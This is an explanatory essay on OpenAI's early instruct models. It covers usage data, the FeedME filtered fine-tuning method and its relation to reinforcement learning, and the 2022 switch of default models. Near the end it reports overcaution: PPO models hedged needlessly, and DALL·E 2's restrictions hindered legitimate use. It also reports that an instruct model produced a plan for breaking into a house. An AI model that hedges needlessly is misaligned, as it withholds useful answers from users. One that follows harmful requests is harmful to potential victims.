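Studies of ChatGPT cover far more people. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share kept falling through December 2025.

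OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same study, also sorts messages by what the user wanted from the model. About 49% were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing" (having the model produce something or carry out a task), and 11% were "expressing", which covers everything else.

The Playground categories match these only roughly. Open and closed question answering made up 15% of Playground prompts, or 26% if all brainstorming counts as asking for advice. Generation, rewriting, summarization, classification and extraction, which are closer to doing, made up 62%. Playground customers thus seem to have wanted finished text much more often than ChatGPT's later users, and answers much less often.

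The most likely reason is that many of them were building products. ChatGPT use shows a similar contrast, with people more than twice as likely to use it for doing tasks at work as outside work, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The table of Playground use cases is probably a better guide to what developers wanted in 2021 than to what the public would want from a chatbot.

The kind of writing help people wanted may also have changed. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* describes ChatGPT's writing help as mainly editing rather than generating text, whereas on the Playground, generation outnumbered rewriting by almost seven to one. Some of that gap must come from definitions, since an email reply built from the customer's own bullet points counted as generation in the Playground figures.

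The customer base did not stay English-speaking. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active ChatGPT users now mainly use another language. It also finds that people have tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as they had at the start. The beta's customers had never used a model quite like it, so some of their prompts probably reflect early experiments more than settled needs.

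*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), an independent study, found that habits also change over a longer period. It used 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to donate their full ChatGPT histories. Among users with long enough histories, the share of conversations in which people mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The participants did paid online tasks and were willing to hand over their chats, so they are not typical of their countries. But the comparison followed the same people over time, so new users cannot have caused the change.

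They also sorted the conversations into OpenAI's categories, and the results looked much like the global ones, with 28.8% practical guidance, 22.0% seeking information and 21.5% writing. When they instead let an algorithm group similar conversations without fixed categories, they found differences between countries that the broad categories had hidden. For instance, the largest group was translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and health in India and Brazil. Ouyang and colleagues' "generation" category could easily hide similar differences.

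In 2021, labelers read customers' prompts and assigned the categories themselves. OpenAI (2026) now uses automated systems to classify ChatGPT messages for its Signals project, which publishes regular usage statistics. It removes identifying details first and excludes people who have opted out of having their data used for training. The newer figures cover far more people, but like the Playground prompts, they don't include what customers' own software sent to the API. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

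## text-davinci-001 and training on top-rated outputs

davinci-instruct-beta had learned only from answers that people wrote. For text-davinci-001, OpenAI switched to FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", and does not appear to have published a paper on it. Outsiders know the procedure mainly from the model index of late 2022 and a short reply by one of OpenAI's researchers.

The index lists four FeedME models: text-davinci-001, the smaller text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001, and text-davinci-002. It gives no training method for text-ada-001, the smallest of the 001 models. *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系* ("The relationship between GPT-3.5, InstructGPT and ChatGPT"), a Chinese blog post that translates parts of the index, does not give one either. OpenAI probably trained text-ada-001 the same way as the other 001 models, but the only evidence is its name.

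OpenAI also cautions in the blog post that models trained with the same method may have learned from different data, because the company generally used the best datasets it had at the time. text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 may therefore not share a training set.

### How OpenAI selected the answers

OpenAI had several existing models answer prompts, and labelers rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7. OpenAI kept only the answers that scored 7, added demonstrations written by labelers, and fine-tuned a model on the combined set.

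Ouyang and colleagues used the same seven-point scale in the InstructGPT project. Their labelers also answered yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. OpenAI's description of FeedME mentions only the overall score, so an answer with an invented fact could end up in the training data if the labeler missed the error or thought it minor.

The procedure can be put into formulas. Let μ₁ … μ_M be the models that wrote the answers, and let s(x, y) be the labeler's score for answer y to prompt x. The kept samples are

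K = { (x, y) : y sampled from one of μ₁ … μ_M given x, and s(x, y) = 7 }

If H is the set of human demonstrations, the training set is

D = H ∪ K

and the loss is the one OpenAI used for davinci-instruct-beta, added up over the larger set:

L(θ) = − Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∈D log p_θ(y | x)

The score only determines whether an answer enters D. Training treats a kept sample exactly like a human demonstration, and an answer that scored 6 is excluded just like one that scored 1.

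These formulas are reconstructed from a one-sentence description. OpenAI has not disclosed how many answers it sampled per prompt, how many demonstrations it added, or whether it gave the two kinds of example equal weight. It also has not said whether it repeated the procedure with newer models.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 prompts and sampled four answers to each. Ten labelers each rate 4,000 answers and give 15% of them the top score, 7 out of 7. OpenAI keeps those 6,000 answers and adds them to 12,000 human-written demonstrations, for a training set of 18,000 examples. Labelers read between six and seven answers for each one kept.

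Many prompts drop out of the training data because none of their answers gets the top rating. If every answer had the same 15% chance of a 7, about 52% of the prompts would have no top-rated answer among their four. In practice, some prompts are much easier than others. If half the prompts were easy, with 28% of answers scoring 7, and half were hard, with 2%, then 5,600 of the 6,000 kept answers would come from the easy half. Human demonstrations can supply the missing hard examples, because a labeler can write a good answer to a prompt that every model got wrong.

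Suppose one of the ten labelers is careless and gives a 7 to 60% of answers, more or less at random. The table compares this labeler with one so strict that they never give a 7.

| | Ten careful labelers | One careless labeler | One overly strict labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written answers kept | 6,000 | 7,800 | 5,400 |
| Of these, answers a careful labeler would have rejected | 0 | 2,040 | 0 |
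| Full training set, with demonstrations | 18,000 | 19,800 | 17,400 |

The careless labeler rated a tenth of all the answers but 31% of the ones OpenAI keeps. About a quarter of the model-written examples, and a tenth of the whole training set, are now answers that should have failed. The strict labeler does much less damage, because OpenAI loses 600 good examples but gains no bad ones.

Rankings are less sensitive to a labeler's generosity. A labeler who adds two points to every score still puts the answers to each prompt in the same order, so a reward model trained on that order would learn the same thing. Random judgments would harm either method. OpenAI could have protected FeedME by having a second person check only the answers that scored 7, which in this example would take 7,800 extra ratings rather than 40,000. It has not said whether it did.

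### Bad outputs, sampling and cost

FeedME uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning and, like RLHF, uses ratings of model outputs. Best-of-n sampling also selects among model outputs, but it does so when a customer sends a request. The model generates n answers, a reward model scores them, and the customer gets the highest-scoring one.

| Method | What it learns from bad outputs | Whether it samples from the model being trained | Main cost |
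|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | Nothing, since it uses no model outputs | No | Labelers write every answer |
| FeedME | Nothing, since it discards them | No, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Labelers rate many answers that OpenAI then discards |
| Best-of-n | Nothing, since the model's parameters stay the same | There is no training; samples come from the model in use | Every request needs n answers and a reward model |
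| PPO | A low reward makes similar outputs less likely | Yes, throughout training | Labelers rank outputs, and training takes far more computing |

If an email scores 6 because it is slightly too long, FeedME leaves it out of the training data, so the model can't learn that the email was nearly right or that length was the problem. If a labeler instead ranks the email below a shorter version, that ranking gives a reward model some evidence about length, and PPO can then use the reward model to discourage long emails.

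Rankings also provide more training signal for the same amount of reading. Four answers to a prompt can be paired in six ways, so the 10,000 prompts in the example would give 60,000 comparisons, compared with 6,000 kept answers. These comparisons are far from independent, and Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling them into one dataset caused a reward model to overfit in a single pass, so they trained on all the comparisons for a prompt together.

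FeedME's advantage over PPO is its simplicity. OpenAI could run it with the software it already used for supervised fine-tuning, and the finished model needed no extra compute per answer. Best-of-n avoids training but multiplies the compute needed for every request. At the 15% rate from the example, a perfect judge choosing from four samples would find an answer worth a 7 about 48% of the time.

### Which models wrote the samples

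Jan Leike, who co-led the team behind the InstructGPT paper, gave the only direct information about where the samples came from. Asked what kind of model had produced the answers rated 7, he said they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models, if any.

This rules out the possibility that FeedME simply trained GPT-3 on its own best answers. The "previously trained" models could have been versions of davinci-instruct-beta, earlier FeedME models, or models trained with PPO.

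There is some evidence that the outputs used for training included some from PPO models, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. According to *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系*, OpenAI took the best completions from all its models, which would include the PPO models if "all" is literal. OpenAI said that it had trained the API's instruct models on the same human feedback data as the models in the InstructGPT paper. Most of the outputs that labelers compared for that paper came from supervised models, but some came from PPO models. If OpenAI reused ratings of those outputs for FeedME, some PPO outputs probably passed the filter.

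Keeping only answers rated 7 would also have raised the share that came from PPO models. If PPO models wrote a fifth of the rated answers and received a 7 twice as often as the other models, they would supply a third of the kept answers. A model trained to imitate those answers can pick up behaviors that reinforcement learning produced, possibly including a tendency towards less varied outputs, even without PPO training of its own.

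### When imitating top-rated answers equals a policy gradient

FeedME can look like reinforcement learning because, under one condition, the two make the same change to a model. Let the reward R(x, y) be 1 if an answer scores 7 and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the chance that the model's own answer earns a 7:

J(θ) = Σᵧ π_θ(y | x) R(x, y)

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y. The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, it equals

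∇J(θ) = E_{y∼π_θ} [ R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where E_{y∼π_θ} means an average over answers that the model in training writes. Researchers call this the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm based on it is REINFORCE. The average update from imitating filtered answers is

E_{y∼μ} [ R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where μ is the model that wrote the answers. The two expressions differ only in whose answers they average over. If the model in training wrote them, μ equals π_θ and the updates are identical. Rejected answers contribute nothing to either average because their reward is 0.

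The equality holds for only one update, because training changes π_θ while the stored answers stay the same. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of REINFORCE that collects new samples after every S updates. With S = 1, this is ordinary REINFORCE. With a larger S, each round moves the model towards a fixed target, the sampling model's distribution reweighted by reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, that target is the sampling model's distribution with the rejected answers removed.

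The equality fails from the start if the samples come from a different model. The next table uses invented numbers for a prompt with three possible answers. The last two columns give the gradient for each answer's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. A positive number means the update raises the logit.

| Answer | Labeler's score | Probability under the source model | Probability under the model in training | Policy gradient | Filtered imitation |
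|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 60% | 10% | +0.05 | +0.52 |
| B | 7 | 20% | 40% | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| C | 3 | 20% | 50% | −0.25 | −0.40 |

Both methods lower the probability of C, because the probability added to good answers must come from other answers. The policy gradient raises the probability of B, because labelers gave B a 7, the top score, and the model already writes it often. Filtered imitation lowers it despite that score. The source model wrote A three times as often as B, so imitation moves the model toward 75% A and 25% B, and the model in training already gives B 40%.

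Importance sampling, a standard correction, multiplies each sample's contribution by π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x). In the example, this ratio is one-sixth for A and 2 for B, which restores the policy gradient exactly. The correction is hard to use on long answers. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out that the ratio for a whole answer is a product of many smaller ratios, and its variance can be excessive. If the model in training gave each token only 5% more probability than the source did, the ratio for a 100-token answer would be about 131. OpenAI's description of FeedME doesn't mention such a correction, and one couldn't be calculated for the human demonstrations because they have no source-model probability.

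Supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration can also be written as a policy gradient. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, with a weight of 1 / π_θ(y | x). They argue that this weight makes training unstable when the model assigns the demonstration a low probability. But in ordinary SFT the trainer supplies the demonstration instead of sampling it from the model, so the large weight cancels against the small probability and does not by itself make the update large. The same form also works for any demonstration, including those used to train davinci-instruct-beta, so the fact that FeedME can be written this way is weak evidence that it is reinforcement learning.

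A looser connection survives when the samples come from another model. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe fine-tuning on filtered data as maximizing a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The argument starts by writing J as an average over the source model's answers, with u = π_θ / μ as the correction. Since u is always at least 1 + log u,

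J(θ) ≥ Σᵧ μ(y | x) R(x, y) log π_θ(y | x) + constant

Filtered imitation increases the sum on the right, and the constant doesn't depend on the model being trained. Training therefore raises a lower bound on J, though J itself may not rise at every step.

The lower bound can be too low to be useful. In the three-answer example, the model in training has a 50% chance of earning a 7, but the bound is −0.14, which gives no information because a probability can't be negative. If training then matched the filtered distribution exactly, the bound would rise to 0.98 and the true chance to 100%. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, note that the bound loosens as the trained model moves away from the source of its data. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) says that a similar bound is exact only when the two models are the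 same. The bound was therefore loose when FeedME training began, since text-davinci-001 started as GPT-3 and few if any of its samples came from a base model.

### The dispute over whether FeedME is reinforcement learning

After OpenAI disclosed the method, alignment researchers disagreed online about what to call it. One agreed that training on human demonstrations was not reinforcement learning, but thought that training on highly rated model outputs was. The researcher argued that repeatedly generating many outputs, scoring them and training the model to imitate the best steers it towards high reward, and compared this with the online decision transformer, which people usually class as reinforcement learning.

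Critics objected that FeedME has no good way of working out which steps led to a reward, a problem known as credit assignment. One gave an example with three recorded paths: state 2 to state 3 earned a high reward, state 1 to state 4 earned a medium one, and state 1 through state 2 to state 5 earned a low one. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, can combine these records to find that the best route from state 1 goes through state 2 to state 3. Imitating the best recorded paths would not reveal that route until someone had tried it.

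This objection would also exclude REINFORCE, which would miss the route too, yet almost everyone counts REINFORCE as reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT setup also made little use of credit assignment over time. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as a bandit environment, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response, and gets one reward before the episode ends. PPO's value function estimates the eventual reward partway through a response, so PPO can assign some credit to individual tokens, but this is a difference of degree from FeedME.

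A better reason to keep the categories separate is that FeedME's dataset stays the same as the model changes. With PPO, the model learns from new answers it generates during training, so it can discover a new kind of answer, get rewarded for it, and produce more like it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) makes the related point that a model fine-tuned on filtered samples can overfit to a finite pool of them.

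The top score also limits what the model can learn. One participant in the discussion argued that if every answer above some bar counts equally, the model will never learn to do better than a typical answer above the bar. FeedME imitates a brilliant answer and a very good one equally because both score 7. A reward model can score the brilliant one higher, but because its scores have no upper limit, PPO can also keep raising them after they stop reflecting quality.

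The case for calling FeedME reinforcement learning depends on two things OpenAI has not confirmed: that the model learned from its own outputs, and that OpenAI repeated the process. Leike's reply is evidence against the first, at least for any single model. One could treat the instruct models as a single learner if each generation imitated the best answers of the last, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that happened. "Supervised fine-tuning on filtered data" is the more accurate description. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* makes the same distinction, contrasting text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which it calls "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model".

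### Later research on filtered fine-tuning

The idea of treating reinforcement learning as a kind of supervised learning is older than FeedME. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, had already asked whether supervised learning could do what reinforcement learning does. Interest grew again in 2025, when many researchers were training models to reason about mathematics. A program can check a mathematical answer, so samples are easy to filter without labelers.

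*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared filtered fine-tuning with several reinforcement-learning algorithms. The filtered method, RAFT, draws four answers to each of 1,024 problems, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats with the updated model. RAFT++ adds importance sampling and limits the size of the correction. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem, so it also learns from wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

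| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT came within a percentage point or so of PPO on both models, even though it trained only on correct answers. This makes it more plausible that FeedME could provide much of the benefit of RLHF. However, RAFT kept drawing new samples from the model during training, which FeedME is not known to have done, and correctness is a clearer standard than a labeler's rating of 7 out of 7.

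RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. The researchers attribute this to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. Once the outputs had narrowed to a few ways of solving problems, the model rarely produced new ones. A variant that kept entropy more stable did better late in training, which supports their explanation.

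But wrong answers did not always help. REINFORCE improved considerably when Xiong and colleagues removed problems for which every sampled answer was wrong. They suggest that such problems produce noisy, misleading updates, and attribute much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to effectively ignoring them.

Training on bad answers is riskier when they come from another model. Le Roux and colleagues show that naive REINFORCE can keep improving its objective without limit by pushing the probability of a bad stored answer towards zero, which eventually ruins the model. This doesn't happen when a model learns from its own samples, because it soon stops producing answers it has learned to avoid. Discarding bad answers also prevents the problem, but it wastes samples and keeps the model closer to the one that generated the data. FeedME used other models' outputs, so discarding everything rated below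 7 was a safe choice. Le Roux and colleagues' algorithm instead imitates good answers as usual and gives bad ones less weight as the model becomes less likely to produce them.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities when it learned a new task. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT at the same level of success on the new task. To test whether this was because the model learned from its own samples or because it learned from bad ones, the paper included 1-0 Reinforce, an algorithm that samples from the model in training but gives wrong answers a reward of 0, so that it never pushes directly against them. This algorithm changed the original model about as little as GRPO did. The important part was therefore sampling from the model in training, which FeedME apparently did not do.

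When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, it matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. They conclude that this balance depends on the distribution a model learns, regardless of the training algorithm. If that holds for instruct models, the undisclosed sources of FeedME's samples could matter more than the label for its training method.

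Older samples sometimes even speed up training. Wang and colleagues analyzed a simplified problem in which a model chooses among K actions and starts with a small probability x of choosing the best one. Ordinary REINFORCE can get stuck on worse actions for at least on the order of 1/xᴷ⁻¹ updates, whereas reusing each batch of samples for about 1/x updates brings the model close to always choosing the best action in roughly (1/x) log(1/x) updates. With three actions and x = 0.01, that is about 10,000 updates against 460, ignoring constant factors. The method's guarantee of reaching the best action still depends on collecting new samples from time to time, indefinitely.

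Attempts to bring filtered fine-tuning closer to reinforcement learning have had mixed results. Qin and Springenberg proposed an importance-weighted version with a tighter bound and reported 66.7% on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) found that this version scored modestly higher than ordinary SFT on filtered answers, averaging 31.86 across five mathematics tests compared with 30.28. In another comparison, on LLaMA-3.2-3B, the weighted version did worse than SFT on one of the tests.

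Reweighting can also make a model worse than it was before training. Zhu and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to training answers the model already finds likely. Training on 10,000 medical questions this way lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average score from 31.4 to 29.2, while ordinary SFT raised it to 33.4. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model raised the reweighted method's score to 42.0. This penalty serves much the same purpose as the one in InstructGPT's PPO objective. OpenAI does not mention a similar penalty in its description of FeedME.

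## January 2022: instruct models become the default

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made its instruct models the default language models on its API, after about a year in beta. OpenAI had removed the API's waitlist only ten weeks earlier, so many of the developers using the new default were probably new to the API.

### The end of the waitlist

OpenAI dropped the API's waitlist on 18 November 2021. By March of that year, more than 300 apps were already using GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat.

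OpenAI said progress on safeguards had allowed it to drop the waitlist. It still reviewed apps before they went live, and its updated content guidelines prohibited uses such as spam, malware and political campaigning. It also banned adult content, because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. OpenAI listed the instruct models alongside a free content filter and tools for answering questions more truthfully, so it was already presenting them partly as a safety improvement.

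### What "default" meant

In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI called the switch the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Customers had been using instruct models since January 2021, so the claim is more accurate for the instruct line as a whole than for the switch.

The older models stayed available. Programs specified a model by name when calling the API, and the base models kept their names until OpenAI retired them in January 2024, so software that requested davinci could continue to use it. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, a Fortune newsletter, also reported that customers could still choose GPT-3.

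OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the default worked in practice. The default would have mattered most to people who had not picked a model, such as first-time Playground users. They could now type a plain request and reasonably expect an answer without learning to write few-shot prompts.

The default was a family of models of different sizes. *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model* gives prices from $0.0008 to $0.06 per thousand tokens, depending on speed and capability. Kahn, however, described InstructGPT as a single model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and *OpenAI Debuts New GPT-3 Model to ‘Align’ With Human Intent* said that it cost less than GPT-3 because it had fewer parameters. Both reporters had apparently read the paper's result about a 1.3-billion-parameter model as a description of the product. The largest of the new defaults, text-davinci-001, descended from full-size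 GPT-3.

### How strongly customers preferred the instruct models

Jan Leike told VentureBeat that about half of the API's traffic was already going through instruct models before they became the default. Customers had to select an instruct model to use one at that point, so the figure reflects their own choices.

It is still hard to interpret, because "traffic" could mean requests or tokens. Suppose a request to an instruct model used a fifth as many tokens as a few-shot request to davinci, roughly what one developer's cost estimate implied. Instruct models would then have handled five-sixths of requests if they processed half of all tokens, but only a sixth of tokens if they handled half of all requests. A few large customers could also have accounted for much of the traffic to either kind of model.

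The instruct models' half share of traffic could understate how many people would have picked one for a new project. Developers whose few-shot prompts already worked had to rewrite and retest them to switch, and not everyone could switch from the start because the instruct models began as a private beta.

OpenAI's other statements included no numbers. Leike told Kahn that human reviewers and beta customers much preferred InstructGPT's responses. OpenAI told developers that it had made the switch after "overwhelmingly positive feedback", according to a notice reproduced in Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT-3 and Codex via the OpenAI API*. On 3 March 2022, OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that developers overwhelmingly preferred the instruct models to base GPT-3.

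Later accounts are more measured. In August, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that customers preferred InstructGPT "on average". They also reported that some customers found its responses significantly less creative than those of base models, which OpenAI had not realized from public benchmarks. This was a significant drawback on an API used mostly for generating new text. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written after ChatGPT came out, Leike says that the majority of customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. The softer wording may not reflect a change of opinion, especially as OpenAI had added text-davinci-002 in the meantime.

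All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which sells the models and did not release the underlying usage data. Evidence from after the switch is also weaker than the earlier traffic figure, because making a model the default increases its use. A new customer might use an instruct model for months and count as a satisfied user without ever trying davinci. The best test would be to see which model customers kept using after trying both on the same task.

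Even so, most customers probably did prefer the instruct models. They were easier to use, they had about half the traffic before they became the default, and OpenAI's admission about creativity makes its account more believable. The evidence doesn't support more precise claims, such as what proportion of customers preferred them or how preferences varied by task.

### The commercial argument for alignment research

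In its March post, OpenAI wrote that basic safety research "offers significant benefits for the commercial utility of AI systems". Its main example was the instruct models, because it had built them to make progress on long-term alignment problems, not for commercial reasons, and developers turned out to want them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already told VentureBeat that the safer, more aligned models were doing much better in the market.

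OpenAI gave a practical reason for this. Instructions are shorter than sets of examples, so they leave more of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, for other uses. OpenAI also said that other safety work had helped customers or might do so. Research on models that look up information online could make answers more useful as well as more truthful. Limits on how fast customers could send requests, which OpenAI had introduced to curb spam, also helped customers control their spending.

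It is less clear that customers were paying for safety. OpenAI said customers preferred models that stayed on task and were less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text, but it did not separate these reasons. A developer could choose an instruct model just because it wrote the requested email. Labelers working on the training data had been told to put helpfulness first, so the models' popularity is better evidence that customers would pay for helpfulness than that they would pay for harmlessness.

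Usefulness and safety overlap, since a model that ignores instructions is less useful and harder to control. They conflict when a safety measure hinders customers. OpenAI acknowledged that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, which would delay profits. It also gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which could help content creators while making the wider information ecosystem worse.

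Leike later gave an example of safety measures that may have driven customers away from OpenAI. The company launched its image generator, DALL·E 2, with tighter restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. The competitors became more widely used, although Leike noted that they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

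### What the training cost

The commercial argument was stronger because the extra training took, by OpenAI's account, less than 2% of the computing and data used for GPT-3's original training. This was also why OpenAI thought the process mostly "unlocked" abilities the model already had. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in aligning existing models was then a better use of money than training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers wanted done.

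Human labor added considerably to the cost. OpenAI mentioned about 20,000 hours of human feedback in its August post, equivalent to roughly twelve weeks of full-time work for each of 40 labelers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's. Leike also recalled that going from collecting prompts to the final human evaluations took about nine months for GPT-3, and that OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing code and data.

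These estimates include work on reinforcement learning. text-davinci-001 did not need PPO, so its final training run may have been cheaper, but OpenAI would still have had to pay labelers to rate the answers. OpenAI has not published a separate figure for this model.

Leike uses "alignment tax" to mean any extra development expense, delay before release or loss of performance that comes from making a model more aligned. One can measure the performance loss by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to make up for it. If the model must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. By the same definition it should be 30%, because the model would have generated one of those four answers anyway.

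Leike argued that the instruct models' performance tax was negative for most customers because they found base models so hard to work with. He thought these customers would probably have preferred InstructGPT even if OpenAI had used much more computing on each base-model answer. This is plausible for tasks where the base model misunderstood the request, but less so for customers who wanted creative writing and found the instruct models dull.

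### The drawbacks OpenAI named

A model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better. OpenAI acknowledged this in its announcement. *OpenAI Debuts New GPT-3 Model to 'Align' With Human Intent* reports that the company also shared a detailed plan the model produced when asked how to break into a neighbor's house. Leike gave VentureBeat the more general example of a user asking for bad or harmful advice.

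OpenAI thought the solution was to train models to refuse certain instructions, but said doing this reliably was still an open research problem. Until that problem was solved, it would depend on reviewing apps, filtering outputs and monitoring for misuse. By March, it had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, including some who used it to promote dubious medical products or role-play racist fantasies. It did not say how many of them had used instruct models, so these cases do not show whether the new default made misuse more common.

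OpenAI said that training the models to follow instructions in English had also biased them towards the cultural values of English-speaking people. Most of the labelers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI added that the average labeler's preference could be the wrong target even for English text. For example, when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, OpenAI thought that group's preferences should count for more.

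OpenAI also reported losses on academic tests. Even the PPO models trained with some of GPT-3's original training text lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP (a reading test), SQuADv2 and translation, although they beat it on HellaSwag. OpenAI worried that fewer people would adopt alignment techniques that made models worse at tasks they cared about.

### Responses from outside OpenAI

Connor Leahy, a cofounder of EleutherAI, told VentureBeat that the performance was "impressive" and showed how far RLHF had come. He was interested in InstructGPT as one of the first uses of RLHF in a consumer-facing product, and expected RLHF to become a standard method for many tasks. OpenAI's use of PPO with reward models for text-davinci-003 later that year supported his prediction, although OpenAI had not trained the product he was discussing that way.

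VentureBeat's reporter was more skeptical, writing that OpenAI had not investigated how labelers might have introduced bias and citing research showing that the average annotator is more likely to mark phrases in African-American Vernacular English as toxic. The reporter also pointed out that RLHF had not yet addressed toxicity in models that handle images or sound.

The criticism about labelers is partly fair, but Ouyang and colleagues did test whether their results depended on the particular people they had hired. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

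These tests show that the models had not merely learned the tastes of a few individuals. However, the new labelers came from the same two suppliers, and most people in both groups could have shared a bias against a dialect. The two groups would then have agreed, and the tests would have missed the bias.

Kahn thought that most companies would value a safer, more trustworthy model once it was capable enough, and that academic benchmarks might not reflect companies' needs. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) made a similar point about benchmarks but warned of a "dark side", because a malicious user could do more damage with a more capable model that followed instructions. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) stressed that the model's behavior depended on the identities and beliefs of the people who trained it.

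### Results that belong to the paper's PPO models

Most of the favorable figures in the coverage came from research models trained with PPO. OpenAI encouraged readers to confuse these with the deployed models by describing the research results and then saying that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default. It disclosed only in a footnote that the deployed versions used a slightly different training method. The following results therefore can't be credited to the models that customers received. Ouyang and colleagues also reported complications that much of the coverage left out.

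| Result for the PPO models | Complication |
|---|---|
| Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model to GPT-3 with 175 billion | The small model was slightly worse than GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods |
| They gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3 | In human evaluations, the researchers called the improvement "small but significant" |
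| They made up information in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarizing a supplied text | The test did not cover questions that require outside knowledge |
| They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful | The advantage disappeared without that instruction, and they were much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic |

The same applies to the 85% preference over GPT-3 and the 71% preference over GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix.

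OpenAI trained the deployed models on the same human feedback data as the paper's models, so they probably improved on GPT-3 in some of the same ways. Labelers preferred the paper's supervised models to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a good prefix, which supports this inference. But the training method affected the paper's results, including those on toxicity, too much for the exact figures to apply to the deployed models.

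The faults that reporters listed also came from the PPO models. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the largest one why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately, then added that the pumpkin might break. Scale (2022), which had supplied some of the labelers, also described inappropriate hedging and trouble with yes-or-no questions in its summary of a talk by lead author Long Ouyang.

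Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging arose because they had told labelers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty. The reward model would have learned to favor cautious answers, and PPO would then have made them more common. text-davinci-001 could have learned to hedge without PPO if labelers gave cautious answers a 7, but it might have hedged much more or less.

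## text-davinci-002: a new base model under a similar name

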